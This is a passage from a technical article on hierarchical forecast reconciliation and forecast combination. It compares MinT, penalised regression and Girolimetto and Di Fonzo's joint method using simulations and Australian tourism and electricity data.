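| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| OLS reconciliation | 8.583 | 7.508 |
| MinT with the true W | 8.569 | 4.343 |
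| Regression on all forecasts | 8.484 | 3.952 |

The improvements in the first case are small, at 0.2% for OLS, 0.4% for MinT and 1.3% for the regression. Nguyen and colleagues write that forecasts from the full history of all three series could do better still, which is true in general but not in this example. The two regions differ only by unpredictable shocks, so the national series contains all the information in past sales about the factor. The best forecast for each region is therefore half the national forecast, which gives a theoretical error of about 8.49. The regression has already reached this error, but MinT can't, because it leaves coherent base forecasts unchanged and so cannot replace the regional forecasts with halves of the national one.

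With inside knowledge, the lowest possible expected error is 4, and the regression came out slightly below that by chance. MinT achieved about 90% of the regression's improvement, even though the forecasts clearly violated its assumption, because the informed forecaster's knowledge affects the gap between the regional total and the national forecast. If that forecaster expects unusually high sales and the others do not, the regional forecasts add up to more than the national one. MinT's covariances reflect the tendency of head office and the other region to forecast too low in such months.

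With this simulation's covariances, a gap of −1 makes MinT raise the national forecast by 1.87 and the uninformed region's forecast by 0.87, and leave the informed region's forecast unchanged. If the firm had the same covariances and its southern team was the informed one, MinT would change its national forecast from 100 to 111.2 and its northern forecast from 46 to 51.2, and leave its southern forecast at 60. OLS would instead lower the northern forecast to 44.

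MinT therefore does pool information, but only the part that appears in the gap. The gap is an imperfect signal because it also changes when the uninformed forecasts change.

OLS reconciliation uses no record of past errors, so its gain shows roughly what the constraint contributes alone. Its reduction in squared error is 15% of the regression's in the first case and 7% in the second.

### Top-down forecasts can be unbiased

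Both regions in the same simulation always have the same expected sales, so half of an unbiased national forecast is an unbiased forecast for each region. Top-down forecasting can therefore be unbiased, contrary to a common claim. For example, *Prediction of hierarchical time series using structured regularization* (2020) reports that, of the traditional methods, only bottom-up gives unbiased forecasts when the base forecasts are unbiased.

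Nguyen and colleagues trace the mistake to a condition in the derivation of MinT. The condition is that a method leaves every coherent set of forecasts unchanged, which is sufficient to keep unbiased forecasts unbiased. Many papers also treat it as necessary, but it is necessary only if the expected sales of the detailed series can move independently. When they all follow a few common factors, a method only has to preserve the combinations that can occur.

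For the firm, a fixed split of 45% and 55% is unbiased if the regions' expected sales always keep that ratio. A new northern distributor would change the ratio and make the split biased, so fixed shares still can't guarantee unbiased forecasts in all circumstances. But the exception matters for accuracy, because MinT selects the best method only from those that meet the stricter condition, and in the simulation the best method overall did not meet it.

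### The Australian tourism test

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the methods on their 112 Australian tourism series, which run monthly from January 1998 to December 2019. Each round used the latest 120 months to forecast up to a year ahead, and the next round started one month later. This gave 144 rounds of one-month-ahead forecasts.

One set of base forecasts came from Box-Jenkins models and another from exponential smoothing, with each series forecast only from its own history. The strength of the penalty in the penalised regressions was chosen by testing it on the last 40 months of each 120-month window.

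The tables show the percentage change in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, over horizons of one to twelve months. Negative figures are improvements. The ridge regression shown uses the data in their original units, and the lasso uses rescaled data. Both include a constant.

With Box-Jenkins base forecasts:

| Method | Nation | States | Zones | Regions | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
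| Bottom-up | +59.1 | +22.5 | +4.0 | 0 | +34.2 |
| OLS | +0.7 | −4.5 | −6.8 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Variance weights | +28.2 | +5.9 | −4.2 | −4.0 | +13.7 |
| MinT with shrinkage | +16.1 | +0.4 | −7.2 | −5.7 | +6.0 |
| Regression, no penalty | +300 | +360 | +380 | +411 | +341 |
| Regression, lasso | +6.4 | −3.5 | −11.1 | −12.3 | −1.1 |
| Regression, ridge | −6.3 | −11.5 | −15.1 | −14.1 | −9.9 |

With exponential smoothing:

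| Method | Nation | States | Zones | Regions | All series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | +34.4 | +13.6 | +2.5 | 0 | +20.6 |
| OLS | −0.4 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| Variance weights | +15.7 | +4.9 | −2.2 | −2.6 | +8.3 |
| MinT with shrinkage | +10.4 | +2.3 | −3.2 | −3.2 | +4.8 |
| Regression, no penalty | +2,403 | +2,809 | +3,364 | +3,516 | +2,778 |
| Regression, lasso | −5.9 | −4.2 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −6.2 |
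| Regression, ridge | −7.0 | −6.6 | −7.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 |

MinT improved the forecasts for zones and regions but made the national forecast worse at every horizon, by 13% to 24% with Box-Jenkins models and by 5% to 13% with exponential smoothing. The national series accounts for about half of the total squared error, so MinT's forecasts were also worse overall than the base forecasts.

Ignoring covariances may be part of the reason. Bottom-up forecasts of the national total were very poor, which suggests that the regional forecasts often missed in the same direction. Variance weights, and to a lesser extent shrinkage, would then rely too much on the regional forecasts. MinT harmed the national forecast less than variance weights did, which fits this explanation.

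Without a penalty, the regression was much less accurate than the base forecasts. Its mean squared error for the nation was 4 times as large with Box-Jenkins models and 25 times as large with exponential smoothing. For the regions, it was 36 times as large with exponential smoothing.

Ridge regression improved the forecasts at every level with both base models. It beat the lasso with Box-Jenkins forecasts, and Nguyen and colleagues think this is because each base forecast contains a little information about many other series. Tourists often visit several places on one trip, so the forecasts for neighbouring regions are very similar, and the lasso is known to perform badly with such predictors. The lasso was more competitive with exponential smoothing, and one version gave the best average result for the national total, a reduction of 8.4%.

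### How much one dataset can show

Nguyen and colleagues report twelve versions of the penalised regression, which differ in the type of penalty, the scaling of the data and whether there is a constant. Ridge regression in original units without a constant was the most accurate with both base models, reducing the error by 11.4% and 8.0%. A forecaster could not have known beforehand that this version would do best. In their theoretical discussion, they had recommended rescaling the forecasts when series differ greatly in size.

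However, the choice of version does not explain the whole result. All twelve versions had lower overall errors than MinT with both base models, and only two did worse than OLS, both with Box-Jenkins forecasts.

Australian tourism is a favourable case for sharing information because the series have similar seasonal patterns, and holidays in neighbouring regions depend on the same weather and travellers. The figures also come from a survey, so the regional ones contain sampling noise. Forecasts for nearby places can help distinguish that noise from real changes. Sales series for unrelated products might have much less useful information in common.

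The regression can also correct a forecast that is biased or varies too much, even if the other forecasts contribute nothing. Hendry and Clements (2002) similarly noted that forecast biases have solutions other than pooling. The tourism test did not include a method that rescales each forecast using only its own past errors, so the results do not show how much of the 10% or 7% improvement came from other series.

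An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of correction can matter a lot. In *Regularized Regression for Hierarchical Forecasting Without Unbiasedness Conditions*, Ben Taieb and Koo (2019) estimated all the reconciliation multipliers by minimising past squared errors. They fitted the multipliers to forecasts of months held out when fitting the base models, whereas Nguyen and colleagues fitted the base models and multipliers on the same months.

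Their penalty pulls the multipliers towards those of the bottom-up method. They chose this target because ideal forecasts add up, so summing the detailed ones would give all the others. Equal weights, the usual target in forecast combination, would make no sense for forecasts of different quantities. They also proved that with unbiased forecasts and enough data, their regression without a penalty gives the same result as MinT.

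Each row of the table averages summed squared errors over 100 hierarchies. The units differ between datasets. The unpenalised results for the real data were very poor, so Ben Taieb and Koo left them out.

| Data | Base model | Base forecasts | Bottom-up | MinT with shrinkage | Regression, no penalty | Regression, penalised towards bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 7 series | Box-Jenkins | 39.32 | 39.11 | 39.15 | 40.23 | 39.29 |
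| Simulated, 7 series | Exponential smoothing | 43.64 | 43.59 | 43.61 | 41.26 | 40.76 |
| Simulated, 126 series | Box-Jenkins | 11.03 | 10.87 | 10.85 | 18.41 | 10.88 |
| Simulated, 126 series | Exponential smoothing | 12.21 | 12.16 | 12.16 | 22.01 | 11.69 |
| Road traffic, 207 series | Box-Jenkins | 34.47 | 32.85 | 32.67 | – | 31.24 |
| Road traffic, 207 series | Exponential smoothing | 36.97 | 32.95 | 33.10 | – | 36.68 |
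| Wikipedia page views, 199 series | Box-Jenkins | 70.98 | 69.71 | 69.31 | – | 69.61 |
| Wikipedia page views, 199 series | Exponential smoothing | 74.01 | 72.43 | 72.78 | – | 72.95 |

The series were simulated from the kind of process that Box-Jenkins models describe. With those models, the penalised regression gained almost nothing. With exponential smoothing, the wrong model for these data, it reduced the error by 6.6% in the small hierarchy and 4.3% in the large one. The detailed series were linked mainly through shocks that hit them in the same month, so the past of one series should have added little to forecasts of another. Most of the gain therefore probably came from correcting a poor model.

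The results for real data were mixed. The penalised regression was the best method for road traffic with Box-Jenkins forecasts, but with exponential smoothing it was much worse than adding up the detailed forecasts. For Wikipedia, all the methods performed similarly. Ben Taieb and colleagues (2017), in *Regularization in Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting*, had reported better results on electricity demand with a related penalised regression that adjusts only some of the forecasts while keeping the constraints.

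No reply to the May 2026 paper seems to have been published yet. A useful next test would be to give every base model the same data and then reconcile the forecasts. Any remaining gain could not come from differences in the data.

### Pooling the data instead

If the benefit comes from information, the firm might do better to share the information itself. Econometricians have raised this objection to Bates and Granger's method. Huang and Lee (2010), in *To Combine Forecasts or to Combine Information?*, quote Robert Engle and co-authors, who wrote in 1984 that the best forecast comes from "combining information sets, not forecasts from information sets". For the firm, this would mean giving head office's model the regional sales histories and everything else the teams know.

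Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, applied this idea to totals and their parts. They proposed putting the component series directly into the model of the total instead of forecasting each component and adding up the results. Their simulations and a test on US inflation supported the proposal. In the working-paper version, they warn that estimation uncertainty can change which method is more accurate, and they recommend selecting variables or summarising them in a few factors. In an earlier paper on inflation in the euro area and the US, they had found that component data improved forecasts of the total only in some situations.

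The usual reply is that the data are often unavailable. Francis Diebold defended combination on practical grounds in *Forecast combination and encompassing* (1989). A year later, he and Peter Pauly wrote, in a passage Huang and Lee quote, that pooling information sets is often "either impossible or prohibitively costly". A survey of professional forecasters, for example, contains their forecasts but not the data and judgement behind them.

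Huang and Lee show that combining forecasts can be better even when all the data are available. A large model has more coefficients to estimate, and the resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of the additional data. Suppose sales depend on two indicators, each with a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1, and the unpredictable part of sales has a variance of 16. We could estimate a single model with both indicators, or estimate a separate model for each and average the two forecasts.

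If the indicators are uncorrelated, Huang and Lee's approximation implies that the average is better when the firm has fewer than 48 months of data. With a correlation of 0.8, the average is better up to about 500 months, because each indicator already contains most of what the other would add. If both options omit a third relevant indicator, the average can be better even with unlimited data.

In their own test, they used twelve predictors to forecast how much US shares would return above a safe investment. Combinations of forecasts with equal or nearly equal weights were generally the most accurate and beat every method that pooled the predictors.

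In the tourism test, Nguyen and colleagues had the history of all 112 series but did not compare their method with models that use all those histories directly. Their proof suggests a simple way to build such a model, because the predictors in X do not have to be forecasts and could be last month's figures for every series. If all the regressions use the same predictors and a suitable penalty, their forecasts will add up without reconciliation.

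Such a model could still leave out what forecasters know from other sources. If the southern team knows about next month's advertising and the firm has no record of advertising plans, the firm has that information only through the team's forecast of 60. The regression can then use that forecast to improve the northern one, even if no one at head office knows why the southern team expects higher sales.

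## Several models for each of several linked series

A firm that cannot access the data behind its forecasts can still collect more forecasts. Suppose the consultant now forecasts 106 for the nation, 50 for the north and 56 for the south, while the firm's own forecasts are still 100, 46 and 60. The firm has two forecasts of each series and wants a single set in which the north and south add up to the nation.

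Girolimetto and Di Fonzo compare three ways to turn the six forecasts into one coherent set. The firm can average the two forecasts of each series and then reconcile the three averages. It can instead reconcile each set of forecasts and then average the reconciled sets. Or it can use their joint method, which finds the coherent set from all six forecasts in one calculation.

### Combining first or reconciling first

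With equal weights and OLS reconciliation, the order makes no difference:

| | Combine first | Reconcile first |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100, 46, 60 and 106, 50, 56 | 100, 46, 60 and 106, 50, 56 |
| After one step | 103, 48, 58 | 102, 44, 58 and 106, 50, 56 |
| After both steps | 104, 47, 57 | 104, 47, 57 |

The consultant's forecasts already add up, so reconciliation doesn't change them. Averaging and OLS reconciliation give the same results in either order because both multiply forecasts by fixed numbers and sum the products. This holds if every set of forecasts goes through the same reconciliation and the same averaging weights are used for every series.

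The order of combining and reconciling affects the results once reconciliation takes account of each forecaster's record. Suppose the firm's forecasts have error variances of 4 for the nation and 1 for each region, the consultant's have an error variance of 2 for every series, and all six errors are independent. If the firm reconciles first, MinT turns its forecasts into 104, 45 and 59, and averaging these with the consultant's gives 105, 47.5 and 57.5. If it combines first with equal weights, the averages have error variances of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Reconciliation then closes half of the 3-unit gap by adjusting the national average, which gives 104.5, 47.25 and 57.25.

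| Procedure | Forecasts (nation, north, south) | National error variance | Error variance of each region | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no reconciliation | 103, 48, 58 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Combine first, equal weights | 104.5, 47.25, 57.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.88 |
| Reconcile first, equal weights | 105, 47.5, 57.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1.75 |
| Combine first, Bates and Granger's weights | 105, 46.8, 58.2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.67 |

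Equal weights suit this firm badly because the consultant is better at the national forecast and the regional teams are better at the regional ones. Bates and Granger's method gives the consultant two thirds of the weight in the national forecast and one third in each regional forecast. The firm can use different weights for different series here, which it can't do when it reconciles first, because reconciling last removes any gap between the national and regional forecasts.

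### One calculation for all the forecasts

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo first posted the joint method in 2024 and have since revised it. It starts by stacking all the base forecasts in one list:

ŷ = Ky + ε

For the firm, ŷ is (100, 46, 60, 106, 50, 56) and y lists the three actual values. The matrix K repeats each actual value once for every forecast of it, so here it is two 3 × 3 identity matrices, one above the other. ε lists the six errors, each the forecast minus the actual value. W, the covariance matrix of these errors, is now 6 × 6 and includes the covariances between the firm's errors and the consultant's.

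The joint method chooses the y that minimises

(ŷ − Ky)′W⁻¹(ŷ − Ky), subject to Cy = 0

Without the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives a combined forecast of each series:

ȳ = VK′W⁻¹ŷ, where V = (K′W⁻¹K)⁻¹

V is the error covariance matrix of these combined forecasts. Sun and Deng had derived this part in 2004 for data fusion, which merges measurements from several sources. However, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo find that it had little influence on forecasters.

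The combined forecasts generally don't add up. With the constraint, the condition for a minimum is

K′W⁻¹(Ky − ŷ) + C′λ = 0, and so y = ȳ − VC′λ

Multiplying by C and solving for λ, as in the derivation of reconciliation for a single set, gives

ỹ = ȳ − VC′(CVC′)⁻¹Cȳ

Both older methods are special cases. If the firm has several models of national sales and no other series, K is a column of ones and there is no constraint. The solution is then

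ȳ = 1′W⁻¹ŷ / (1′W⁻¹1)

These are Bates and Granger's weights for any number of forecasts. If the firm has one model for each of several series, K is the identity matrix, V equals W and ȳ equals ŷ, so the formula for ỹ reduces to MinT.

The joint method is also MinT applied to a larger system. The firm can treat its six forecasts as forecasts of six quantities with four constraints. Three constraints set the firm's version of each series equal to the consultant's, and the fourth sets national sales equal to the regional total. MinT then produces two identical copies of the joint solution.

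Assuming unbiased base forecasts and a known W, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo prove that no series ends up with a higher error variance than it had in any model's forecast or in the incoherent combination ȳ. They also prove that no other coherent, unbiased method with fixed multipliers has a lower error variance for any series. Neither two-step order can therefore do better, although either may do as well.

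### When two steps are enough

If the errors of different series are uncorrelated, the joint method reduces to combining first. Each series gets Bates and Granger's weights, calculated from the forecasts of that series alone, and MinT then reconciles the results. The example above meets this condition, so no unbiased linear method can bring its summed error variance below 1.67.

The forecast errors of linked series are usually correlated. For example, if an unexpected order arrives in the north, northern and national sales both exceed their forecasts. The joint method can use these correlations to combine the forecasts as well as to reconcile them.

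For example, suppose we ignore the national forecasts and all four regional forecasts have an error variance of 1. The errors of the firm's two teams have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because they share a view of the economy. The consultant's errors are independent of each other and of the teams'. The table shows how far the combined forecasts move from the teams' forecasts towards the consultant's.

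| Consultant's forecasts compared with the teams' | Each series combined separately | Joint method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units higher in both regions | 2 units | 2.6 units |
| 4 units higher in the north, 4 lower in the south | 2 units | 0.7 units |

The teams' forecasts tend to be too high or too low together. When the consultant's forecasts are higher than the teams' in both regions, both teams may well be too low. When the consultant's forecast is higher in one region and lower in the other, the consultant is more likely to be wrong. Bates and Granger's method can't distinguish these cases because it combines forecasts for one series at a time.

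All three procedures give the same forecasts if the models' errors are uncorrelated with one another and every model has the same error covariance matrix. The models are then equally accurate, so the joint method takes a simple average of their forecasts and reconciles it using the common matrix. Reconciling each model's forecasts with that matrix and then averaging them gives the same result.

### Models that cover different series

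Forecasters often cover only some of the series. The consultant might know the national market but have no opinion about the regions, as in the original example. The firm then has four forecasts: 100 and 106 for the nation, 46 for the north and 60 for the south.

Reconciling first is impossible in this case, because the consultant's single forecast is not a set to reconcile. The joint method needs only a different K, with one row for each available forecast. For the firm, the rows are:

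| Forecast | Nation | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office, 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Northern team, 46 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Southern team, 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Consultant, 106 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the errors are independent, with variances of 4 for head office, 1 for each team and 9 for the consultant. The two national forecasts combine to 101.85, with an error variance of 2.77. This is 4.15 below the regional total of 106. Reconciliation gives 104.26 for the nation, 45.13 for the north and 59.13 for the south.

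The consultant's forecast lowers the national error variance from MinT's 1.33 to 1.16. It also lowers each region's error variance from 0.83 to 0.79, although the consultant did not forecast the regions, because a better national forecast gives a better indirect forecast of each region.

Combining first would give the same result here because the errors are independent. With correlated errors, it would again leave some information unused.

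### Ignoring covariances between models

The joint method needs a much larger covariance matrix than MinT. With 20 models for each of 7 series there are 140 forecasts, so W has 9,870 distinct entries. A firm with a few years of monthly data can't estimate that many reliably, even with shrinkage.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo therefore recommend setting all covariances between different models to zero. They keep the covariances between series within each model's set of forecasts, because reconciliation relies on them, and shrink each model's matrix separately. In the example with 20 models, this leaves 20 matrices with 28 separate entries each, or 560 in total. The method then finds the coherent set of forecasts with the smallest total distance from all the models' sets, measuring each distance with that model's own matrix.

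The simplification assumes that the models' errors are unrelated. This is seldom true, because all the models miss the same unpredictable part of sales. Suppose that part has a variance of 10, and head office and the consultant also make independent errors of their own, with variances of 4 and 9. The best weight on head office is 9/13, or 0.69. If the firm treats the total errors as independent, it uses their variances of 14 and 19 and gives head office a weight of 0.58.

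Ignoring the shared part moves the weights towards equality but reduces accuracy only slightly here. The true error variance is 12.95, compared with 12.77 for the best weights and 13.25 for equal weights. The bigger problem is that the firm would calculate an error variance of 8.1 for its combined forecast. This is less than the unpredictable variance of 10, so the firm should not use the simplified matrix to judge how uncertain its forecasts are.

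Another weakness is that Girolimetto and Di Fonzo estimate the matrices from each model's errors on the data used to fit it. A model that overfits will look more accurate than it is and get too much weight. The joint method also doesn't correct bias, so the user has to remove it beforehand.

### A simulation with up to twenty models

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo simulated a total, two middle series and four bottom series. Each bottom series was the sum of two hidden factors and a random shock. The models' forecasts reflected the factors, fully or in part, but not the shock, and each model added its own noise.

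They used six settings, which differed in how strongly the forecasts responded to the factors, how long changes in the factors lasted, whether some models were noisier than others and whether the models were biased. They ran each setting with 4, 10 or 20 models and with 50, 100 or 200 past errors for estimating the covariances, which made 54 configurations. They simulated each configuration 500 times and tested the forecasts on 100 further periods.

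The table shows the change in mean absolute error relative to equal weights without reconciliation. It covers the case where every model fully reflected the factors, with 100 past errors.

| Method | 4 models | 10 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, reconciled | +3.7% | +12.3% | +15.9% |
| Weights from covariances, no reconciliation | +1.4% | +3.3% | +4.4% |
| Combine first, equal weights | −5.4% | −2.1% | −1.0% |
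| Reconcile first, equal weights | −8.5% | −4.1% | −2.2% |
| Joint method, recommended version | −10.6% | −5.3% | −2.8% |

The advantage over equal weights shrinks as the number of models grows. Averaging many models already removes most of their individual noise, and reconciliation can't reduce the errors caused by shocks that no model predicted.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo report that the joint method was the most accurate in 51 of the 54 configurations when every model forecast every series. Their detailed results suggest at most 49, because combining first with covariance-based weights was more accurate in five of the nine configurations where the models responded to the factors to randomly different degrees.

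All five had 10 or 20 models. In the most extreme case, with 20 models and 200 past errors, combining first reduced the mean squared error by 17% relative to equal weights, while the joint method reduced it by 10%. The covariances between the models' errors indicated which models deserved more weight, but the recommended version of the joint method ignores them.

However, estimating all the covariances was usually worse. In the table's setting, with 20 models and 100 past errors, the joint method with the full covariance matrix had a mean absolute error 28.6% higher than equal weights, even after shrinkage.

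Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also ran simulations in which each model's noise was unrelated across series. In four of the six settings, the joint method that used no covariances was slightly more accurate than the recommended version. This fits the theory, because covariances within a model's set were less informative in these simulations.

### The same simulation with missing forecasts

In another version, about 40% of the models forecast regularly and the rest only intermittently, so most series had gaps in their records. The joint method performed best in 50 of the 54 configurations. In the other four, all with 20 models and only 50 past periods, combining the forecasts with equal weights before reconciling them did better.

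Gaps were very harmful to methods that estimated separate weights for each series. With 10 models and 100 past periods, in the setting shown above, mean squared error relative to equal weights changed as follows:

| Method | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Weights from variances, no reconciliation | +48% |
| Weights from covariances, no reconciliation | +73% |
| Combine first, weights from variances | +56% |
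| Combine first, equal weights | −12% |
| Joint method, recommended version | −14% |

A likely reason is that a model with only a few recorded errors can look very accurate by luck and receive most of the weight. Equal weights in the combining step avoid this risk and still give the firm most of the joint method's gain.

### Australian electricity generation

For a test on real data, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo used daily Australian electricity generation, with 15 series for individual energy sources and 8 for combinations of them. They forecast each series with three methods: a Box-Jenkins model, a version of exponential smoothing for complicated seasonal patterns, and a method that separates the seasonal pattern from the rest of the series before forecasting. The first forecasts used 140 days of data, and each later round added a day. This gave 226 forecasts for one day ahead and 220 for seven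 days ahead.

The table shows errors relative to equal weights without reconciliation, averaged over all 23 series and all seven horizons. Figures below 1 are improvements.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.033 | 1.039 |
| Best single model, reconciled | 1.024 | 1.026 |
| Weights from variances, no reconciliation | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Weights from covariances, no reconciliation | 1.031 | 1.091 |
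| Combine first, equal weights | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Combine first, weights from variances | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Combine first, weights from covariances | 1.022 | 1.077 |
| Reconcile first, equal weights | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Joint method, recommended version | 0.984 | 0.981 |

Averaging the three models without reconciliation was more accurate than reconciling the best one. Using estimated covariances between the models gave worse forecasts than using equal weights, as in many earlier studies of the forecast combination puzzle. The joint method was also less accurate when it used the full covariance matrix, with a mean absolute error of 1.027 instead of 0.984.

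The leading methods differ little in accuracy. The joint method had a mean absolute error 1.6% lower than equal weights, 0.7% lower than reconciling first and 0.4% lower than the best version of combining first.

Its advantage was largest for short horizons. One day ahead, it reduced the mean squared error relative to equal weights by 5.2% overall, 8.8% for the combined series and 3.2% for the individual sources. By the seventh day, the overall reduction was only 0.1%. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo describe the joint method as the most accurate at every horizon, but in their figures, reconciling first had a lower mean squared error from the fifth day on.

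They also tested whether the differences could be due to chance. For each series, they calculated a model confidence set, which contains all the methods that did not differ significantly in accuracy from the best one at a chosen confidence level. The table gives the number of series for which each method was in the set at the 95% level, based on absolute errors.

| Method | One day ahead | One to seven days ahead |
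|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 13 of 23 | 18 of 23 |
| Best single model, reconciled | 18 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Equal weights, no reconciliation | 20 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Combine first, weights from variances | 23 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| Reconcile first, equal weights | 21 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Joint method, recommended version | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

Over the whole week, the test ruled out equal weights for only one series, and it ruled out the joint method for only one as well. A difference of 1 or 2% may still be real, since less than a year of daily forecasts is too little data to confirm such a small difference. The evidence against relying on a single model is stronger. In separate pairwise tests of one-day-ahead forecasts, the joint method was significantly more accurate than the best single model for 52% of the series.

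On these data, a grid operator who needs coherent forecasts would lose little accuracy by combining and reconciling in two steps, in either order. The joint method has a clearer advantage when different models cover different series, but the electricity test did not include that case.

### Other uses of the two-step orders

Combining forecasts and then reconciling them predates the joint method. Spiliotis, Petropoulos and Assimakopoulos (2019), in *Improving the forecasting performance of temporal hierarchies*, did this with monthly, quarterly and yearly forecasts of one series, which also have to add up. They tested it, among other changes, on monthly series from two of Makridakis's forecasting competitions and reported better accuracy and less bias.

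Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman (2024), in *Hierarchical time series forecasting in emergency medical services*, also combined first. They forecast the daily number of incidents for an ambulance service in Great Britain, divided by type, priority, health board and control area, using data from October 2015 to July 2019. Combining several models was more accurate than using any one of them alone, which supports combining but doesn't show which order is better.

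Reconciling the forecasts before averaging them did well when Di Fonzo and Girolimetto repeated Hollyman and colleagues' tourism test in *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation*. Averaging the two reconciled sets was the most accurate method across all series in all seven comparisons of forecast horizons. It was the most accurate in six of the seven for the sums, but in only two for the detailed series.

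The sets of forecasts being averaged can also come from different hierarchies rather than different models. *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering* (2024) groups detailed series with similar behaviour to create new middle levels. The best grouping depends on the data, so the paper reconciles the forecasts under several groupings and averages the results with equal weights.

Forecasters can also combine only the most detailed forecasts and use the bottom-up method for the rest. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) builds its forecasts from sales of each item in each store, with an equal-weight combination chosen in advance. It tests estimated weights and reconciliation as alternatives.

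### Software

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo provide the joint method in FoCo2, a free package for the statistical language R, and have published the data and code for their electricity test. They also used FoReco in their calculations, which reconciles one set of forecasts at a time. *FoReco and FoRecoML* explains that FoReco handles constraints across series, across time or both, while its companion FoRecoML replaces the linear formulas with machine learning. For several forecasts of a single series, Wang and colleagues point to the R package ForecastComb, which calculates Bates and Granger's weights.
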